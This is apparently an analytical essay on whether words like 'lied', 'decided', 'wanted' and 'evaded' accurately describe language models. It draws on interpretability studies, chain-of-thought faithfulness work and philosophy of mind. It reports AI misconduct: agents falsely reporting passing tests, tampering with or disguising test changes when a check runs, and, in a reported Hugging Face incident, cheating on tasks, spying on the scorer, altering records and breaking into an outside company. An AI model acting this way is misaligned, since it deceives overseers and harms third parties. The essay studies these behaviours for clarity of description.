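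The same test applies to the AI agent. Researchers could tell the model that the user will accept the work whatever the report says. If the model then reports the three failures, it probably wrote the false report to get the work accepted. If it still writes "All tests pass", it may only be acting out of habit. The habit could come from training that rewarded such reports, but under the definition that history would not count as a present intention.

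Oddly, this definition lets the defender deceive without having any belief about its own strength. The defender stands its ground whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength. By the first condition, it then has no belief about its strength, even though it has observed it. It still counts as a deceiver because the definition requires only that it not share the attacker's false belief. This requirement is close to Carson's weaker belief condition and to everyday bluffing, but looser than the traditional definition of lying. Researchers can use the definition to decide what to look for in a chatbot, but Sahbane and colleagues tested their methods on two very simple games, not on language models, so their results don't show that any chatbot meets it.

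### Is the liar the model or a character?

Shanahan and colleagues would deny that the model itself lied in any of these cases. In their view, it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs or intentions, so it can't deliberately deceive people or make an honest mistake, though it can play a character who does either. A later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), describes this framing as a way to use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

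On this account, "The model lied" is short for "The model played a character who lied". Similarly, Iago lies to Othello, but the actor playing Iago doesn't.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the customer with the heater, unlike Othello, is outside the play. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses an actor who delivers a line about his life being too short and wants the audience to believe that he himself is dying. On the traditional definition he is lying, so playing a part doesn't rule out lying if the performer wants people outside the play to believe something false. Shanahan and colleagues accept that, in practice, someone tricked into sending real money would find it little consolation that the chatbot was only playing a role.

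"Role play" is also a human term, and it seems to require someone to play the role. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that a language model can "pretend", because people who pretend keep their own identity alongside the one they adopt, and a model may not have an identity of its own. The same doubt applies to "role play". Shanahan and colleagues admit that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, and also describe the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

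The role-play account causes a problem for MASK. The model may play a helpful assistant when asked neutral questions and a dishonest press officer when pressured. The belief would then belong to one character and the false statement to the other, so neither would have lied. A defender of MASK can reply that both characters come from the same program, which has the correct information in either case. This reply is stronger if the press officer's answers depend on that information, for example if they are false only where the truth would be embarrassing.

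Shanahan and colleagues were mainly writing about models before developers train them to behave like a particular assistant. They say it is unclear how such training affects their account, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. Most people now use models that have had a great deal of this training. Attributing false reports about tests to a character is informative if the reports disappear when the user changes the prompt. If they continue under almost every prompt, we can't predict anything more by saying that the character lied than by saying that the model lied.

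### What people say about robots that lie

Philosophers' definitions of lying are partly attempts to describe how people use the word, and in *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested how people use it. He gave 333 American participants a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but he tells the guest that she isn't in the hotel. In half of the stories she is in her office, and in the other half she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true.

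When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When the statement was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every group, about three quarters or more also said that Ken had intended to deceive the guest.

The story doesn't mention that intention, so participants inferred it. But it says what Ken "thinks", and it describes the robot as able to make its own decisions. The experiment therefore shows how people use "lie" once they accept that a robot has a belief. It can't show that any actual robot has one. A reader who hears only that a chatbot gave a false answer also has much less information than Kneer's participants.

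The results also bear on whether a liar must intend to deceive. When the statement was false, about 10% more participants said that Ken had lied than said that he intended to deceive the guest. Some people apparently don't think that lying requires this intention, as Carson would expect. In other experiments that Kneer cites, most people said that someone who tells an obvious falsehood is lying even if everybody knows the truth, but they also thought that the speaker intended to deceive.

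Participants could answer only yes or no, so some may have meant "lied" figuratively. Kneer mentions related work in which people could say that a machine had "knowledge" in quotation marks, and most declined. The accidentally true statements are better evidence that participants meant "lied" literally. A camera that gives a true impression hasn't lied even figuratively, yet most participants said the robot had lied when the manager really was out. They can't have meant only that its words were false or misleading, so they were probably using "lie" in its ordinary sense.

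## What would make it true that a model decided something or evaded a check?

The evidence someone needs for "the model decided" depends on what they mean by "decide". The verb has at least five uses that matter for language models, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- Settling an outcome, as when the last goal decides a match. The outcome only has to depend on whatever decides it.
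- Computing a yes or no, as when a program decides whether a number is prime. This takes a procedure whose answer depends on the question.
- Selecting among represented options, as when a chess program decides between two moves. Something in the system has to stand for each option before the selection and affect which one wins.
- Selecting for reasons, as when a doctor decides against a drug because the patient is pregnant. The selection has to depend on considerations that count for or against the options.
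- Committing to a later act, as when Mary decides on Monday to leave on Friday. Something has to last from Monday and guide what she does on Friday, unless she changes her mind.

The order isn't strict. Someone who decides on a whim to go swimming tomorrow has made a commitment without much of a reason.

Language models easily meet the two weakest conditions. An AI agent's output can determine which file a program opens. A model that filters spam decides, in the programmers' sense, whether each email is spam, even if it gets many wrong. It is harder to establish that a model selects among options it represents, because a system can end up in one of two states without representing the other, as a ball does when it rolls into one of two gutters.

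### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a line of verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that its researchers had expected something like this. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

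To see what happened in between, the researchers trained a more readable program to imitate part of the model's computation. The program breaks the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

An active feature might have no effect on the output, so the researchers tested the "rabbit" features by suppressing them. The model then produced endings such as "a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The researchers also injected features for words that didn't fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended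 with the injected word in 70% of cases. The researchers tried the intervention at different points in the carrot poem, and it worked only at the line break.

Injection shows what a strong intervention can make the model do, while suppression is better evidence of what it normally does. Together they make it fair to say that the model selected "rabbit" from options it represented. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed planning in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are the successes.

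Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence comes from a few examples and one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models. For each one, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. The second line then tended to end in the new rhyme, and the words before the rhyme often changed too. One model's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They did the same with questions answered by a noun, where adding the difference could also change whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

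Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering rhyme features in Qwen-3 models changed the rhyme only in the larger ones, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters.

Results also depend on where researchers intervene. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal activity at the line break. The classifiers worked well on the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In the Gemma model, up to 63% of the lines switched to the other rhyme. Almost none did in the Qwen and Llama models, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout the second.

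Information can be present at some point in a model without the model using it there. A model that keeps referring back to "fright" while it writes the next line is following a rhyme scheme, but this doesn't show that it picked "night" in advance.

Failing to find a plan is weak evidence, too, that there isn't one. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that rhymes are unusually easy to detect because verse is so common in training text that models develop separate features for rhyming sounds. Models may plan code or recipes in ways that these methods can't detect.

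### Does random sampling count against a decision?

In the carrot example, the researchers always took the most probable piece of text, so chance played no part. Software usually picks each piece with some randomness, and one could object that chance then makes the decision, not the model. But if randomness were all that prevented models from deciding, anybody could make a model able to decide by changing one setting.

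Noise doesn't rule out human decisions either, since the drift-diffusion model of quick choices includes it. It matters how much of the outcome depends on random sampling. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of an automatic scorer. When a user asked it about law schools, it listed some and then added irrelevant advice. Lindsey's team restarted it 50 times from the end of the list. In 42% of the runs it told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it urged the user to vote.

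Saying that this model decided to recommend voting would be misleading, because from the same starting point it recommended something else almost as often. But its internal activity did largely determine that it would give one of these two kinds of advice. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the scorer's biases, the two figures fell to 6% and 0%. The model is a bit like a couple who decide to eat out but toss a coin to choose between two restaurants.

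Restarting a run from several points can also show when a choice became settled. Suppose the chatbot in Shanahan and colleagues' guessing game named a teapot every time someone regenerated its last reply. We could then reasonably say that the choice was decided before that reply, but not that the chatbot had picked the teapot at the beginning.

### Why "it decided because" needs more support

Suppose a manager hires the owner's nephew and says she chose him because he was the best qualified. We can doubt that this was her reason, even if she believes it, without doubting that she decided to hire him. Now suppose an AI agent picks one of two software libraries and writes that it did so because that library is faster. The log shows which library the agent picked, but doesn't establish why. To test the agent's explanation, researchers would have to swap the speed figures and see whether it switches.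 They should also swap the order of the libraries, in case it picks whichever is listed first.

The agent's written reasoning can't replace such tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers judge written reasoning by the answer it leads to. The answer can be right even if the text misdescribes how the model reached it.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Internally, one pathway had computed an approximate sum, near 92, and another had computed the last digit, 5.

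In another case, a user gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly, so it worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 and presented that as the result of a calculation. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, which the model could calculate, its written steps matched its internal computation.

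A larger study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested whether 12 open models acknowledge hints. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards one answer, such as the user's opinion. When the hint changed the answer, models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. These rates also depend on how researchers classify the texts. Young reports that three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

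Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They had models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They also found that a hint could partly influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

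So written reasoning that leaves out the hint may still have helped to produce the answer. But an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor is still misleading. The manager may have weighed the nephew's qualifications, and they may have made some difference, but her explanation misleads if she would have rejected the same application from a stranger.

Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes an experiment on one small model. At each stated step, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which a fact was different. For 76.9% of the steps, the answer changed as they had predicted. The more common test, which edits the text of the reasoning, gave 88.2% on the same items. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls such text-editing tests noisy because the result depends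 on how the model interprets the edited text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanation of one answer helped another program predict the model's answer to a related question. But an explanation can help predict answers without identifying their cause, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it.

### When has a model committed itself?

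A model's answer may be settled before its written reasoning indicates it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answers of two large models from their internal activity during reasoning. They also had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. On questions that mostly required recall, the classifiers could identify the final answer much earlier than the model reading the text could.

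On hard science questions, the classifier and the reader improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, and their rates were closer than before for the other model. A journalist who writes that a model "is still weighing the options" could therefore be right about a hard problem and wrong about an easy one, even if the reasoning texts look alike.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on two sets of tasks to see whether they decide to use a tool before writing any reasoning. A simple classifier, applied before the first word of reasoning, predicted the choice with a score above 0.9 for each model on each set of tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

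The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between runs with and without a tool call, and used it to push the models toward or away from calling a tool. When the models wrote out their reasoning and the push was strongest, between 11% and 79% of the choices flipped, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction. A similar push based on an unrelated distinction flipped none. In one run, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under the push, it produced reasoning that ended with setting the volume to 100.

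Esakkiraja and colleagues take their results as evidence that models can encode a choice before they deliberate in text. But they kept applying the push while the models were writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the first word fixed the choice. A choice can also be predictable before anyone has made it, just as a waiter may know what a regular customer will order before the customer opens the menu. The classifier's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in the remaining cases.

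An AI agent's commitment can also be a sentence it has written. The agent may write that it will install a library and then rerun the tests, and do both many steps later. That sentence remains in the text the model processes at every step. Researchers can delete the sentence and see whether the agent still reruns the tests, or block the installation and see whether it looks for another way to get the library. If the plan guides what the agent does and the agent keeps pursuing it despite such obstacles, "It decided to install the library" describes more than a single output.

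### Three claims behind "evaded"

"The model evaded the check" can express three claims, which need different evidence:

- The check did not catch the output. To establish this, it is enough to compare the output with the check's result.
- Training favoured outputs that the check misses. This is a claim about the model's history, and it requires a comparison with a model that had different training.
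- The model adjusts its behaviour to whether a check is running. To test this, researchers have to run the model both with and without the check.

Suppose an AI agent that repairs programs sometimes takes a forbidden shortcut by tampering with the tests. An automatic check always catches the agent when it deletes a test, but never when it rewrites a test so that the test can't fail.

Model A has had no training with this check. Developers make two copies of it and train them further, withholding the reward whenever the check catches a shortcut. In model B's training the check always runs. In model C's training it runs in half of the tasks, and a line in the log shows whether it is on. The developers then give each model 1,000 tasks with the check on and 1,000 with it off, with the same line in the log. The counts in this table are invented:

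| Model | Check | Plain shortcuts | Disguised shortcuts | Shortcuts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | 198 | 21 | 198 |
| A | Off | 203 | 19 | – |
| B | On | 9 | 212 | 9 |
| B | Off | 11 | 208 | – |
| C | On | 10 | 205 | 10 |
| C | Off | 196 | 22 | – |

The check missed some shortcuts taken by each of the three models. Model A evaded it 21 times in the weakest sense of the word, although its training had nothing to do with the check.

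Model B disguises its shortcuts about ten times as often as model A. B started as a copy of A, so B's further training is the likely cause of the difference. But B behaves the same way when the check is off, just as a stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is nearby.

Models B and C look almost identical with the check on. Only the runs without it show that C then goes back to plain shortcuts. The number of C's disguised shortcuts differs by 183 between the runs with and without the check, whereas chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 30 between two sets of 1,000 tasks at these rates. C's training also favoured outputs that the check misses, which is presumably why C adjusts its behaviour.

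All three models take about 220 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks, whether the check is on or off. A developer who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that training had nearly stopped B and C from taking shortcuts.

Even model C may not represent the check. It may have only learned to disguise its shortcuts when the log contains a line indicating that the check is on. Some moths dive when they hear a bat's ultrasound, and jangling keys can set off the same reaction, so a moth can avoid bats without representing them. The developers could add the line to the log while the check is off. If C then disguises its shortcuts, it is responding to the line and not to some side effect of the check, such as a slower computer.

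They could also reveal the check in ways C never encountered in training, such as in an email from a colleague or a settings file. If C adjusted to all of them, a reaction to one familiar line could no longer explain its behaviour. They would get better evidence by finding the internal activity that distinguishes the two situations and altering it without changing the text, as in the rhyme experiments. Showing that a classifier can detect the difference wouldn't be enough, because a model may not use all the information a classifier can detect in it.

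Summerfield and colleagues, who want experiments on AI scheming to have proper controls, mention a study in which models could tell tests from ordinary conversations quite reliably when asked. The result shows that the models can make the distinction, but not that they behave differently because of it.

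## Can talk of aims be accurate if the question of a mind is left open?

Suppose that model C passed every further test and disguised its shortcuts whenever it had information from any source that the check was on. A critic could still say that it only behaves as if it wanted to get past the check, because it has no mind and so can't want anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much that distinction matters.

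### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended talk of machine beliefs in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

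His simplest example was a thermostat, to which he ascribed three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He knew that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he included them because they make the general theory simpler, much as counting zero and one as numbers does in mathematics. He expected such ascriptions to be most useful for machines whose structure people only partly know.

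McCarthy's first condition seems to count against his own example, the thermostat. If Anna believes that the room is too cold, she may shut the window, fetch a jumper or complain to the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. The thermostat's "belief" lets us predict only that the heating will come on, and we could predict that from an equally short description of the switch. An AI agent is more like Anna, because the information that a test failed may affect its report, its next command and its answer to a question. If it does, "believes" conveys more of what it conveys about a person, but researchers have to check that the information has all these effects.

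### Dennett's lectern

Dennett's intentional stance takes McCarthy's second condition further. Someone who adopts the stance works out what a thing ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, and then predicts that it will do what makes sense given both. A chess player can't calculate what a computer's circuits will do and probably doesn't know its program, but can still predict that it will take an undefended queen.

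Dennett himself raised the worry that the stance works on everything. We could say that a lectern wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, believes it is already there and therefore stays put. He answered that we learn nothing new about lecterns this way, whereas the chess player learns something by treating the computer as wanting to win. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that beliefs are real in the way patterns are. A pattern exists if some description is much shorter than a list of every detail and still gets most of the details right. In his view, such a pattern is enough to make it true that the computer wants to win.

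Dennett also tells of a chess programmer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but no part of the program contained anything like that sentence. If he is right, failing to find a feature that stands for an aim in a language model doesn't show that the model lacks the aim.

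Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a well-known counterexample to views that rely on behaviour alone. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. There are far too many conversations for anyone to build it, but an observer could predict its replies by attributing beliefs and aims to it, as accurately as they could predict a person's, even though it would only be looking up stored replies. Anyone persuaded by this example also needs evidence from inside a model, such as the experiments on rhymes.

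The stance is also too flexible if observers apply it only after the event. When a chess computer does not take its opponent's queen, they can say that it suspected a trap. They can avoid such after-the-fact explanations by stating the computer's aim and beliefs before it moves and then checking what it does.

### Searle's lawn

John Searle thought that this missed the point. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared a thirsty person with a "thirsty" lawn that nobody has watered. The person is literally thirsty, but the lawn only behaves as if it were. He warned that if behaving this way were enough for having a mind, everything would have one. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to get to the bottom and were choosing the easiest route.

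Dennett's answer to the water example is that physics already predicts where the water will go, so saying that it wants to go there adds nothing. If someone dams the stream, the water rises until it spills over, but a sign saying that the valley is closed has no effect on it. An AI agent may well change how it goes about a task because of something it has read.

Searle would not have accepted this answer, because he didn't think that prediction could establish a real want. In his view, a system needs the causal powers that brains have in order to have real wants and beliefs, and these are connected with consciousness. But he gave no test for which other systems have those powers, so he and Dennett could agree about everything model C will do and still disagree about whether "wants" is literally true of it. Someone who sides with Searle can still say "The model behaves as if it wanted to get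 past the check", which is a claim that experiments can refute.

### From "it answered" to beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), start from plain descriptions of what chatbots do instead of from a theory of mind or the details of the computation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions.
2. Answering a question takes knowledge, knowledge takes belief, and acting takes intention.
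3. Therefore ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions.

They set aside the question of consciousness. They reject the reply that the program is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of how something works doesn't rule out that it also has beliefs. They also reject the objection that the program invents facts and reasons badly, since people can do both.

A critic can accept the first step and still resist the conclusion. "The almanac answered my question about the tides" is literally true even though almanacs have no beliefs, so "answer" has a literal use that doesn't entail belief. If the first step is true only in that use, the second doesn't apply to it, and the argument switches between two senses of a word, as does the one about fireflies that "know" they are deceiving. If Cappelen and Dever mean "answer" in the sense that requires knowledge, they need to show that chatbots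 answer in that sense.

A chatbot can answer a new question, explain its answer and correct it when the user points out a mistake, whereas an almanac contains only the answers printed in it. The more of this a system does, the harder it is to explain its behavior without saying that it has information it can use for many purposes. Dennett and Searle disagreed about whether that amounts to belief.

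### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers proposes a way to describe a model's aims without settling whether it has a mind. In his terminology, a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and "quasi-desires" work the same way. Saying that a model quasi-wants to pass a test leaves open whether it really wants to. The definition doesn't require experience, and it allows researchers to study what a model quasi-wants while the philosophical debate continues.

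The weak point is that a single piece of behaviour can fit more than one quasi-want. An agent that reports three failed tests as passes may quasi-want to please the user or to get the work accepted. To tell which, an observer has to find a situation in which the two would lead to different behaviour. People can also easily drop the prefix. A journalist, for example, is unlikely to write that a model "quasi-wanted" something.

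Chalmers also asks what has these states, since one model can produce thousands of conversations at once. He favours something closer to the individual conversation than to the model behind it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents based on the same model sometimes argued with one another, so an aim of one agent was not necessarily an aim of "the model".

Adrian de Wynter has built a neural network inside a computer game, which is a good test of these views. If computing the right things is enough to have aims, it seems a computer game could have them, which many people will find absurd.

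People who use the intentional stance don't have to say that every such network wants something. If the network is small enough, a short table of its inputs and outputs predicts everything it does, and talk of aims adds as little as it does for the lectern. But suppose somebody built a complete language model this way. It would be extremely slow, but it would produce the same words given the same text and random choices, so predictions based on aims would work just as well. Dennett would have to accept that this system has aims, and Searle would take that as a reason to reject Dennett's view.

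The example is a bigger problem for claims about feelings than for claims about aims. It is hard to believe that events in a game could add up to pain, but easier to believe they could add up to a chess program that protects its king. The aim would then belong to the chess program and not to the game, just as the aim of a chess program on a laptop doesn't belong to the laptop's spreadsheet.

### "Civilizations" and "self-sacrifice"

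These questions became a public quarrel in August 2026. On the 29th, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the Hugging Face incident for people who found the official reports hard to follow. He described three successive "civilizations" of agents and compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He wrote that agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found one another's messages, and that they "died" when their runs ended.

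Patel wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves. The agents were supposed to get a secret code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program, but they had found another way to work it out. They expected the scorer to check for cheating, so some planted hidden programs to report what the scorer did, then let it run on their own work. If the scorer failed them, the other agents would know what it looked for. One agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" after weighing this up.

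Hurley (2026) collected the reactions in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. The objections to such language began a day before Patel's account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had described "self-sacrificing altruistic behavior" by the agents. In response, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked safety researchers to stay rigorous and to stop using loaded words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". The neuroscientist Anil Seth then called Patel's account "dangerously misleading".

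Hurley finds that people's employers don't predict their opinions. Henry Shevlin disagrees with his colleague Kasirzadeh. At OpenAI, Sam Altman calls the technology a tool, while a researcher known as Roon defends the human framing. Hurley lists three complaints by the critics: the words overstate the evidence, divert responsibility from companies, and prepare the public to grant AI a moral standing it hasn't earned. Only the first concerns whether the words are accurate.

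According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Seth said that the agents merely carry out their code, and compared them to water that "finds its way down a slope". Searle used the same example, and it has the same weakness here. Nobody wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. Unlike water, they were also influenced by what they read, since their ideas about the scorer came partly from a published paper on the test.

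Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, made a more detailed case in a New York Times column, which La Nación published in Spanish as *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana*. He accepts some anthropomorphism, and says that his dog loves him, but he thinks human terms do not let us predict what models will do. In his account, the models wrote text that other models read and used as a prompt, which is what they are for. He also argues that cheating and not cheating are no different for a model, since only people care whether an answer comes from algebra or from the answer sheet.

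The agents' behaviour counts against that last claim. The instructions permitted only one method, and agents that had already seen the code by a forbidden one called themselves "poisoned" and tried to alter the record of what they had done. They may not have cared about cheating as such, but whether a method was permitted affected what they did.

Weatherby thinks the models were following a cultural script from their training, a kind of cybercrime adventure story that they wrote as they went along. This explanation is a serious alternative because language models learn from many stories. If it is right, hacking tasks should bring out such behaviour more than other tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, told Patel in an interview that they had found no particular evidence of this. OpenAI had reported that an agent also broke out and cheated on a biology task with a missing or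 broken tool. Cotra thinks it mattered more that tasks were impossible, but the investigators couldn't test this because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

Costa (2026) argues in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that researchers across the field habitually project intentions and personas onto AI systems, and that this affects both how they design safety studies and how they interpret the results. This is a real danger when researchers write a scenario that includes a role for a villain. It applies less to the Hugging Face incident, which nobody had designed as a test of loyalty or betrayal.

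Even critics of these words find them hard to avoid. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* denies that the agents were ambitious or loyal, and says that they were merely optimizing their token budget (the amount of text they could process) "in service of the goal they were tasked to pursue". But the dispute is about whether the agents had a goal and pursued it. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, is more consistent. He denies that the model wanted to escape or that the agents wanted to sacrifice themselves, and points to the incentives of the people at the laboratories. Those incentives may explain why security was poor, but not why the agents attacked Hugging Face rather than another company.

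In an addendum, Patel replied that the agents' behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention and motivation. The fullest defence of using such concepts is Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. We say that Amazon wants something although the company has no feelings, and that Hamlet wants justice although he is only words on a page. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers. Similarly, he argues, treating AI agents as broadly human-like explains why they cooperated, formed a hierarchy and gave things up for the group, while someone who regards them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each of these behaviours.

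Goedecke's list also includes agents that argued or refused to cooperate. People do both, so calling the agents "human-like" fits whatever they did and doesn't predict any of it. His chess example is better because it leads to a specific prediction. A program trying to protect its king should respond differently to a threat against the king than to a threat against a pawn.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers defines an AI's "wants" without reference to feelings. As Cheung quotes him, he means only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which the AI has as a result of its training. He considers it practically certain that AI has wants in this sense, and cites the incident as evidence.

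This definition depends heavily on which aim counts as "reasonable", and training a model with a reward doesn't settle that. Cheung infers that such a model wants the reward, which is the inference Turner warned against. The agents at Hugging Face weren't in training at the time, so a good score would not have changed the model's weights. Cotra's explanation for why they still pursued one is that developers would reject a model that made an effort only in training. If so, the tendency to pursue high scores continued where no reward was available.

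### Which words do any work?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière takes a position between the two camps. He argues that some intentional descriptions summarise a lot of behaviour in a few words and yield testable predictions, while others are only decorative. On this view, a reader can accept some of Patel's words and reject others.

The word "civilization" seems to add nothing useful to "a group of agents that coordinated through a message board". Patel defends the word by pointing to the secret channel, the hierarchy, the coordination and the shared goals, but the plainer description covers those facts and supports the same predictions. "Civilization" does suggest that knowledge passes to successors, and later agents did find the old board and adopt its techniques, but we could predict that just from knowing that later agents can read the old messages. Similarly, "giddy" doesn't seem to imply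 anything beyond "the agents began to use the board as soon as they found it".

"Self-sacrifice" is a better candidate. Leaving aside any feelings of courage, it means that an agent gave up its own chance of passing to benefit others. The rival description is that these agents thought they would fail anyway and had nothing to lose, and one did write that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But Patel cites another that was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget and did so partly because the information would be valuable to many others. Cotra adds that agents would accept the loss for a large benefit to the group but not for a small one, and that several considered the sacrifice and declined.

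Researchers could test which description fits by comparing "poisoned" agents with agents that still had a good chance of passing. If only the poisoned ones ever volunteered, "They had nothing to lose" would describe the events better. If others also volunteered, and did so more often when the information was valuable to the group, "sacrifice" would be accurate in this limited sense. Calling them "brave comrades", as Patel does, would still be wrong without some evidence of fear.

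The agents' own use of such words doesn't settle the matter, because they learned to write from human text. Cotra says the investigators at first couldn't tell whether the agents' talk of "holds" and "vetoes" had a function or was "some sort of weird play-acting". They could tell only after they traced the projects and saw one agent propose work, others join in and still others build on the results. A "veto" has a function if agents stop when they receive one. The investigators did rely on an AI model to read the huge number of transcripts, and agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. Cotra doesn't think the model withheld anything, though.

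### If the agents had known how the scorer worked

The agents were mistaken about the scorer. According to Patel, it checked only whether they had the right code, and they could produce the code within hours of setting up the board. All the later work on altering records, studying the scorer and breaking into Hugging Face served to get past a check that didn't exist. Suppose, then, that they had learned the truth as soon as they had the code, for example from a copy of the scorer's program. Different descriptions of the agents lead to different predictions:

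| Description | Prediction |
|---|---|
| They wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would check their methods. | They submit the code. The other projects stop, and nobody attacks Hugging Face. |
| They wanted to increase the group's knowledge and powers. | Many of the projects continue, although the agents can already pass. |
| Training had strengthened a response: impossible tasks and access to the shared software store lead to messages and break-ins. | Much of the activity continues, because the task and the software store are the same as before. |
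| The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text from its internal numbers and the text so far. | None, unless somebody runs the computation. |

The first two descriptions are intentional and the last two are mechanistic. The last is true whatever the agents do, so it isn't an alternative to the others. Running the model on the changed text would give the right answer, but that would be observing the behaviour rather than predicting it from a description.

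We can also extend a mechanistic description to match the first prediction, by adding that text about a lenient scorer makes agents submit earlier. The description then needs a second addition for a scorer that reads only the last page of the record, and a third for one that accepts any code of the right length. "They wanted to pass" covers all of these cases once we know what the agents have read. If this explanation keeps giving correct predictions, it compresses their behaviour in Millière's sense, and Weatherby is wrong to say that such terms predict nothing.

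The known facts of the incident suggest a mixture. Cotra says that training had apparently strengthened the use of the software store as a message board and some kinds of break-in, but that it can't have directly strengthened the entire plan, because the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. She thinks they got their ideas for the projects from the paper about the test, and that a paper describing a different kind of check would have led to different projects. That favours the first description. But many agents gave vaguer reasons for the attack, such as exploring or being generally helpful to the group, which fits the second.

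An experiment would need a similar model and impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment. Half the agents would find the scorer's real program among their files, and the other half would find an irrelevant file of the same length. The researchers would write down the predictions beforehand and count how many agents submitted the code immediately. They would also have to ask the agents how the scorer worked, since an agent that dismissed the file as a trick might carry on for the reason given in the first description.

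### Too little anthropomorphism

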